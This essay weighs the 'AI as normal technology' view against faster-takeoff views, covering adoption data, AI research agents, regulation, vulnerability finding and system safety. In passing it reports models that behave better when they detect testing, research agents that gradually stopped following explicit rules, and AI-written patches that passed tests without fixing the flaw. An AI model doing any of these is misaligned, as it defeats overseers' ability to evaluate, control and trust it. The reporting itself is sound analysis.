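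Caution slows the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer models are harder to check. Epic's sepsis tool shows why checking is difficult. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it looked accurate in testing partly because doctors had already spotted the illness.

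Their main example of slow diffusion is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that the benefits took about forty years to show in productivity statistics. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, so they saved little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the order of production. They also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom.

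If AI follows the same path, regulators will have time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that faster invention would make little difference, because they expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use. The break-ins of 2026 are an exception, since they happened during tests.

### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion in a minute. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

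Such figures can overstate how much people rely on AI, because someone who asks one question a month may count as a user. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. But informal use weakens one of the speed limits, because a hospital can't test a tool that it doesn't know its doctors are using. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* repeats a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools their employers have banned.

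Rare use of AI can also matter a great deal. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs based on an odd formula, and four popular AI models suggested the same approach when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denies that it used AI. If an official did take the formula from a chatbot, one conversation affected most of the world's trade but would barely show up in a survey of working hours.

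The AI Futures Project cares most about three groups of users: governments, armed forces and AI laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not cover armed forces. The laboratories matter most to the dispute because they face little regulation, their staff know the technology better than anyone, and they can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it.

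The group also doubts that the speed limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because AI learns inefficiently from experience, and that could improve. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no single moment when AI begins to improve itself, but gradual improvement can still be too fast for legislatures to keep up with.

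### How much were people using AI in late 2026?

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely depending on which businesses are counted. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American business establishments used AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41% in October, according to a calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two higher estimates. In September, 55.9% of the payments company Ramp's American customers paid for an AI product. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for something, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The overall Census figure is the best guide to the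 whole economy because it includes many small firms.

Business use of AI is growing quickly. The share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then began to ask about AI in any business function, which raised the measured share to about 18%. It has since risen to 25%, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. (Since October, because of an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence", which may also affect the answers.) By comparison, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his power station.

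Most use is still light, however. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate from workers' own reports that generative AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in early 2026. That is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

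Few firms have noticed much effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. AI's most visible effect on hiring so far has been in construction. Lichtenberg reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's normal trend would predict, while companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023.

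This looks like both the early decades of electrification, when the new machines were in place but the gains had not arrived, and the beginning of an exponential curve. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in a year, an increase of about half a percentage point, or a third. It will reach 10% around 2040 if it keeps adding half a point a year, or in 2031 if it keeps growing by a third each year. The series began in late 2024 and is too short to show whether the growth is linear or exponential.

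National averages would also miss an acceleration that began inside a few companies, which is where the AI Futures Project expects it.

### Can AI agents do AI research?

Scores on technical tests have risen much faster than business use. For example, one Claude model produced far more working attacks on Firefox than the model before it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly beat about 90% of human candidates on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work requires judgement about questions with no single correct answer.

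AI research contains both kinds of work. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks that a computer can score, such as making a small language model train faster. In July 2026 OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping train a smaller model. But a researcher also has to choose a question worth asking, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when an approach has failed.

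Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model designed for tables of data is being used on data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

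On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The reviewers thought the agents began with sensible ideas, close to the reviewers' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other failed to build a detector and wrote a paper arguing that none could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents regularly consulted an AI reviewer. It rejected every draft, and they added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

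The agents did much better at engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The agents were also honest, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their well-known position in this debate could have influenced the work. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a second test that used OpenAI's own software. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts to have AI write a research paper. Three failed, and one was accepted at an experimental conference that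 required AI authors.

A more serious limitation is that the evidence goes out of date quickly. Developers have released stronger models since July. Even in July, Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's best model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

The experiment also tested complete delegation, but research could speed up a lot without it. A person might choose the question, watch for dead ends and leave the engineering to agents. The speedup depends on how much of the work agents can take over, a relationship computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes some parts of research 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the faster parts took up half the total time before, research overall goes about twice as fast. At 90%, it goes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about 50 times.

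Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster work on tasks a computer can score will lead to explosive progress by itself. If many stubborn bottlenecks remain, such as poor judgement, scarce chips or slow real-world experiments, even a hundredfold speed-up elsewhere would do little for the overall pace. If the bottlenecks are easy to remove, they expect dramatic gains, and they consider the question open. Raising the share of research work that is sped up a hundredfold from 90% to 99% would make research more than five times faster again. They also say they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improvements that a computer can score, AI agents may already be good enough to speed it up considerably.

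### How have the normal technology predictions fared?

Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions. One is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They think good human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as anyone can be, because such events depend partly on chance.

Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster will say 70% and score 0.21 on average, while one who says 60% will score 0.22. Knowing the exact odds improves the score very little in this case. It helps more when people misjudge the odds badly, so the prediction depends on how often trained forecasters do that.

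In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead of every AI model on its benchmark. It projected that models would catch up in about November 2026. A tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead of human forecasters, but a little more improvement in the models could then refute it.

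They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that most tests of persuasion cost the person being persuaded little or nothing, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues partly meets this objection. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while an AI model or a person tried to talk them into particular answers. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. Even so, the AI was better at talking people into wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. This counts against the prediction for small stakes. It provides little evidence on whether an AI could talk someone into giving up their savings, which no ethical experiment could test directly.

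Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that general-purpose AI would soon work without developers building a separate application for each important use. This prediction has proved less accurate for work done on a computer. The agents in the research experiment ran on general-purpose software, with no instructions specific to either research question. A similar agent had already built and released an iPhone app by itself. But general agents remain unreliable when they work for several days. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents gradually stopped following explicit rules, and both resulting papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Ignoring rules in this way could be dangerous in a hospital, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest.

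### Misuse doesn't wait for adoption

Hospitals adopt AI slowly because a wrong answer can kill a patient, but criminals who use it for fraud have no such reason to wait. If a criminal sends a million AI-written emails and only one in 10,000 fools its reader, there are still 100 victims, and the failed emails cost almost nothing. Criminals also don't need a regulator's approval or a reorganised workplace.

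Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat misuse separately from accidents and don't rely on slow adoption to contain it. They also don't expect developers to prevent it by training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email often contains nothing to show whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They put more trust in defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. Defenders can use AI too. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software.

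But these defences have to spread through the same slow institutions as any other technology. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers around the world. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not yet installed the fix.

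## Should regulators use ordinary tools or exceptional ones?

If defences spread slowly, a government may want to act before AI does much harm. It could use the tools it already applies to factories, cars and drugs: taxes, liability, compulsory insurance, disclosure, standards and permits. Or it could take stronger powers over who may build and release the most capable models. The ordinary tools work best when someone can measure the harm, the company can pay for it, and people can repair it. Only some AI harms meet these conditions.

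### Taxes, liability and insurance

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities according to the damage they do to outsiders. Such a tax would work for AI's emissions. An efficient gas-fired power station emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At the EPA's estimate of $190 of damage per tonne, the tax would be 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as American factories pay for the electricity itself. The owner of a data centre would then have a strong reason to look for cleaner power.

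A tax on the risk of a serious accident is much harder to design, because nobody can measure the risk. A government could instead tax the computing power that developers use to train models, but that wouldn't reward caution. If two companies each spend $1 billion on computing, a 10% tax costs each of them $100 million, even if one takes five times as much risk as the other.

Some proposed AI taxes could compensate people but wouldn't make a model safer. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax", which would give governments a few per cent of AI companies' revenue to redistribute. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which they say AI has harmed.

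Liability partly avoids the measurement problem because a court can look at damage that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think it suits AI better than judging risks before release. But they note that it is often unclear what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Liability also deters too little when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

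In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge a company extra for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a type of accident usually does $10 million of damage, but about one in 1,000 would do $1 trillion. No company could pay for the large one, but if courts charged an extra $1 billion for each small one, the company would on average pay for the whole risk before any catastrophe occurred. However, a court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure without any record of past catastrophes.

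Weil would also require some developers to carry insurance. This would make money available for victims and give the insurer a reason to check on the company. In 1866, a year after the Sultana exploded, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn what made them dangerous. Insurers have much less experience with AI accidents, and in late 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The worst losses would also be too large for insurers to cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, have roughly $700 billion in capital, less than the $1 trillion in the example.

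Nuclear power is a useful precedent. American reactor owners must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, they all have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI developers would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear law caps what the owners owe, so the public bears the risk of any costs above the cap.

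### Disclosure, standards and permits

After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress required factories to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law set no limits on those releases. Even so, reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, though some of the fall may have come from changes in how factories counted them.

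Disclosure is a popular way to regulate AI because it interferes little with what companies build. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, prefers it to government approval of models. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to report harmful incidents, partly because the AI Incident Database relies on news stories, which are selective. They also say very little is known about how criminals use AI. But companies can disclose only what they know. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a January 2026 break-in only months later, after searching its own records.

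A standard requires every company to take a particular precaution. For example, a government could require developers to disconnect machines from the internet before running dangerous tests on them, and an inspector could check this without estimating any probabilities. Clear rules can also help an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that registrations of small drones rose quickly after American regulators settled the rules for them in 2016. But they warn against crude categories. A rule for all "high-risk" uses of AI in insurance, for example, might treat reading a scanned form the same as refusing a claim. Regulators also can't write a standard for a danger that has no known precaution.

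A permit lets the government stop a product before it does any damage, so it could work even if the harm would be permanent or the company couldn't pay for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Economic theory gives some support to a fixed limit for such risks. In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed that a limit is safer than a tax when a regulator is unsure what precautions will cost and the damage rises steeply beyond some point.

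A regulator that issues permits must be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which is hard because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malicious people can ignore a licensing rule.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat licensing as nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Other examples are export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can withstand, limit and recover from harm. Resilience includes preparations such as better software security or early warning systems.

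Their main objection to nonproliferation is that governments can't enforce it for long, because many organisations publish their training methods and training costs keep falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to train a model of similar quality for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million six years later, and a rule that at first covered a few giant companies would eventually cover thousands of small ones.

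Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions create single points of failure. If only a few companies may build powerful models, much of the economy will depend on them, and one flaw could affect everyone. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. Restrictions would also leave few outside researchers with enough access to study the models' safety. A developer that doesn't trust its users might give its chatbot access to their search histories to help it judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor think choices like these would give AI systems more power and increase the risk.

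Many resilience measures would be worthwhile without AI. *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call* notes that an AI-designed virus would probably spread much as flu does, so better ventilation, broader vaccines and wastewater monitoring would help against both. Making it harder to fake a caller's phone number would reduce fraud by both human and AI callers. The essay names two possible exceptions with few precedents: permanent mass unemployment and a superintelligence that takes control of the world.

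Bernardi and colleagues compare the choice with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adapt to the warming they fail to prevent. They illustrate adaptation with a criminal who sends AI-written emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make the attack harder by hiding employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files. It can reduce the damage from a successful attack by mixing false documents with the real ones.

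The comparison with climate change supports adaptation only as an addition to restrictions. Only 27% of the climate finance that Bernardi and colleagues cite goes to adaptation, and few people would propose building sea walls while letting emissions rise without limit. Bernardi and colleagues want to use both approaches for AI too.

### Thompson's case for extraordinary powers

The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires the normal technology essay and accepts much of its economic argument, since unemployment was still low and even radiologists' jobs were increasing. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he asks what would happen if the essay were wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas AI that learned to improve itself could quickly develop abilities that would strain laws and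 governments.

He concludes that AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even the people who build it. This "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* partly answers this by arguing that powerful technologies have usually had unpredictable social effects. But failing to predict how people will use a product is different from failing to predict what the product can do.

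Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an extraordinary measure. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They don't rule out such measures, but the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it.

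Encryption is one of their precedents. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. It also wanted a way to read any scrambled message, and it criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. If the government had succeeded, it might have made everyone less secure.

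Kapoor and Narayanan compare controls on AI with those on nuclear weapons, which have worked fairly well, though they took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They say the nuclear controls were enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They see no equivalent obstacle in AI, since rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop the spread of powerful models would therefore need ever stronger powers. It might begin with licences, then ban open-weight models, and eventually restrict where AI researchers could travel. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

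### How strong is their reply?

Two of the three marks of an extraordinary measure also describe much ordinary product law. Drug approval and explosives licences take effect before anyone is hurt, and they burden sellers who mean no harm. So a licensing law for frontier models that Congress passed after normal debate would be no more extraordinary than these rules. Kapoor and Narayanan could still object that a language model has far more harmless uses than dynamite.

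The precedents also support their conclusion less clearly than they suggest. Letting encryption spread carried limited risk because the software itself couldn't hurt anyone. The nuclear nonproliferation regime was expensive and imperfect, but probably worth having. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Frontier AI also has a physical bottleneck for now, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of scarce chips. This limits how many developers can reach the frontier first, though it won't stop others from matching an older model more cheaply.

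The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how long a restriction can delay the spread of a dangerous capability. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model was skilled at attacking software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight Chinese model had similar abilities about five months later. In the meantime the defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that by early October nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the Chinese model. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used.

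A five-month restriction helps only if defenders can use the time to prepare. If hospitals need 24 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, for example, the restriction would cut their exposure from 24 months to 19. If extra funding also halved their preparation time, they would be exposed for only seven months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that temporary limits can help defenders, so their disagreement with Thompson is partly about where governments should put most of their effort.

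The most serious weakness in their case, which they admit, is governments' "underwhelming" record on resilience. They say decades of accumulated procedure and opportunities for veto have left the United States bad at ordinary policymaking. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies, while restricting a few AI developers needs far less cooperation. The two policies should be compared as governments would actually carry them out, and on that basis restrictions may do better even if they work for only a few months.

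Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a country that relies on restrictions will be unprepared when they fail. That is a good reason to invest in defences, but not a reason to remove restrictions before the defences exist. Their reply is also mainly about misuse. If a developer loses control of its own model, limits on outsiders' access won't help, but better software security might.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the website LessWrong, rejects the view that AI is a normal technology but argues that the policy conclusions drawn from that view may still be right. Its reason is that if AI is abnormal, it is more important not to slow the development of defences.

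### Software security as a test of resilience

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner didn't intend to allow. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding many of these flaws, and that the tools helped defenders more than attackers. AI has now made flaws much easier to find.

Software makers and researchers recorded more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. They had recorded another 93,450 in 2026 by November 9. The monthly total rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, Greig (2026) reports in *Google*.

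Attackers haven't kept pace with this growth. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reported that the number of flaws newly known to have been used in attacks was equal to 1.4% of the number newly recorded in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Newly recorded flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while those newly known to have been used in attacks rose by 10%, to 495. AI-discovered flaws were no more attractive to attackers than others, with 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, used in attacks.

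A steady or falling percentage can hide a growing problem, because 1.4% of a larger number is more flaws. According to Google figures reported by Greig, 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Attackers are also getting faster. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. He thinks it is too early to tell whether attacks will catch up, since many occur months or years after publication.

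A defender's discovery of a flaw can help attackers if users are slow to install the fix. In a case from February, an AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which many organisations use to control access to their systems. Within four days of the announcement, one group of attackers was using the flaw, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week. Google suspects that attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to look for new flaws.

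### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, AI models find software flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had been able to check only about 6,000. By November 2, the number of possible flaws found had reached 37,966.

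Sources disagree on how many of these flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 of them since early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that figure. But *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 flaws with an available fix, and that the company had reported only 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers. On those numbers, maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws they were told about. The public records also leave out fixes that large companies make quietly in their own products. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain why its criticism is so sharp.

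Even on the more favourable figures, most reported flaws remain open. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and a false alarm can take them hours to investigate. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, judged six to be minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws reported by Cornelißen's own smaller project, which tested every finding first. But a better scanner can't reduce a backlog if it finds 100 real flaws a week and maintainers have time to fix only 60.

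AI might also help write the fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious, complex software flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known method of attack without wrongly changing how the program worked. Both models usually failed. They often blocked one method of attack but not another, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying problem. Six flaws are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since, but the results suggest that skilled engineers still needed to supervise the work.

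From January 2027, Anthropic will usually give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day wait was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw soon, but other AI models increasingly do. The company accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It will suggest fixes where it can and agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. If a maintainer needs 60 days to fix a serious flaw and gets no extension, the flaw will be public and unfixed for 30 days, whereas it would have stayed private until the fix was ready under the old deadline.

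So far the evidence supports part of the case for resilience. Attackers have not exploited most of the newly discovered flaws, even though no government has banned AI that finds vulnerabilities. But defenders now have more reports than they can handle, and funding maintainers would probably do more good than funding the search for more flaws. These figures also don't measure damage, and a single flaw like the one WannaCry used could do more damage than hundreds of minor ones.

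### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of exceptional measures worry that these measures will draw attention away from discrimination, fraud and other harms that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its current harms or its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

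Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about extinction. The public therefore seems able to worry about both, at least right after reading a few headlines.

The experiments didn't test whether legislators can do the same. Parliamentary committees have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets, so time or money spent on one problem may leave less for another. Years of news coverage could also affect people differently from a few headlines. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make ordinary people stop caring about bias or fraud.

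### What both camps would do now

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and soon surpassing people. In November 2025 its authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the normal technology view would have failed if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree about how likely that is. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it anytime soon.

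Both groups still support many of the same policies. They want developers to explain their safety measures publicly, and independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end. They want legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also want governments to employ enough experts to follow what the companies are doing, and they think current AI should not have independent control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

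Both groups also think alignment is unsolved and expect tests to miss some misaligned behaviour, so they advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They support using AI for defence and think its spread through the economy is generally good. They agree that rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret, so they want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

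Most of these measures resemble the disclosure and inspection rules that apply to other industries. The clearest exception is watching for a secret surge in AI's research ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree less with *AI 2027* as AI becomes more capable. They would still rely on several kinds of control, while *AI 2027* considers it essential to solve alignment before anyone builds strong AGI. *AI 2027* accepts that people might eventually hand important decisions to AI systems that had been rigorously shown to be safe, but it doesn't consider anyone close to showing this.

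The sharpest conflict is over measures that would spread power over AI more widely. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour more competition, open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one. They believe this would make society less dependent on any single company or agency. They acknowledge that the same measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. If such a system is possible soon, each additional developer is another that could lose control of one, and governments could monitor five companies more easily than 500.

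Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could reverse some of the measures, for example by merging several regulators into one or ending funding for new competitors, but it could not recall open models that people had already downloaded.

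## Should AI be made safe by ordinary safety engineering?

A law can require companies to prevent accidents, but engineers still have to work out how. Engineers who build aircraft, missiles and chemical plants use a discipline called system safety, in which they treat an accident as a failure of a whole system of people, rules and machines. If AI accidents have similar causes, AI developers could use many of the same methods.

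### Accidents without a broken part

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

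In a 1984 book, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that what he called "normal accidents" are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and where each event follows the last too quickly for people to work out what is wrong. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep.

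Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. In her method, engineers first identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They then write constraints that keep the system out of those states, and make someone responsible for enforcing each one. A constraint can be a physical barrier, a line of code, a working practice or a law. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) recounts that Leveson proposed the account of accidents behind this method in the early 2000s and later turned it into a step-by-step hazard analysis with her colleague John Thomas.

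Leveson argues that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because, although no part had broken, its sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded and the software treated it as a landing. The engines then shut off about 40 metres above the ground.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. For example, engineers might remove a bias from software that predicts crime, but officers could still use the software to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests would then become data for the next version.

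Dobbe lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate picture of how the process works. Most of these were missing when Dutch authorities, using risk-scoring software, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. In Dobbe's analysis, the authorities relied on illegitimate information, had no picture of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards against one. Many families fell into debt and had to give up their homes.

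Leveson also argues that blame gets in the way of safety. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, most news reports focused on the driver, who had been looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them from trusting the automation too much. Under those conditions, another driver might well have made the same mistake.

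### The sepsis alarm, level by level

Epic's software for predicting sepsis is a good case for this method because researchers have studied it unusually closely. The hazard is a patient with untreated sepsis. An alarm reduces that hazard only if it goes off before the doctors suspect the illness.

The model therefore needed a constraint excluding inputs that record anything doctors do because they already suspect sepsis. The original version broke it by using antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor.

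Epic's tests should have caught the mistake, but they had a similar flaw. The company identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of the illness from when a doctor intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, who led the university's first evaluation, said Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it.

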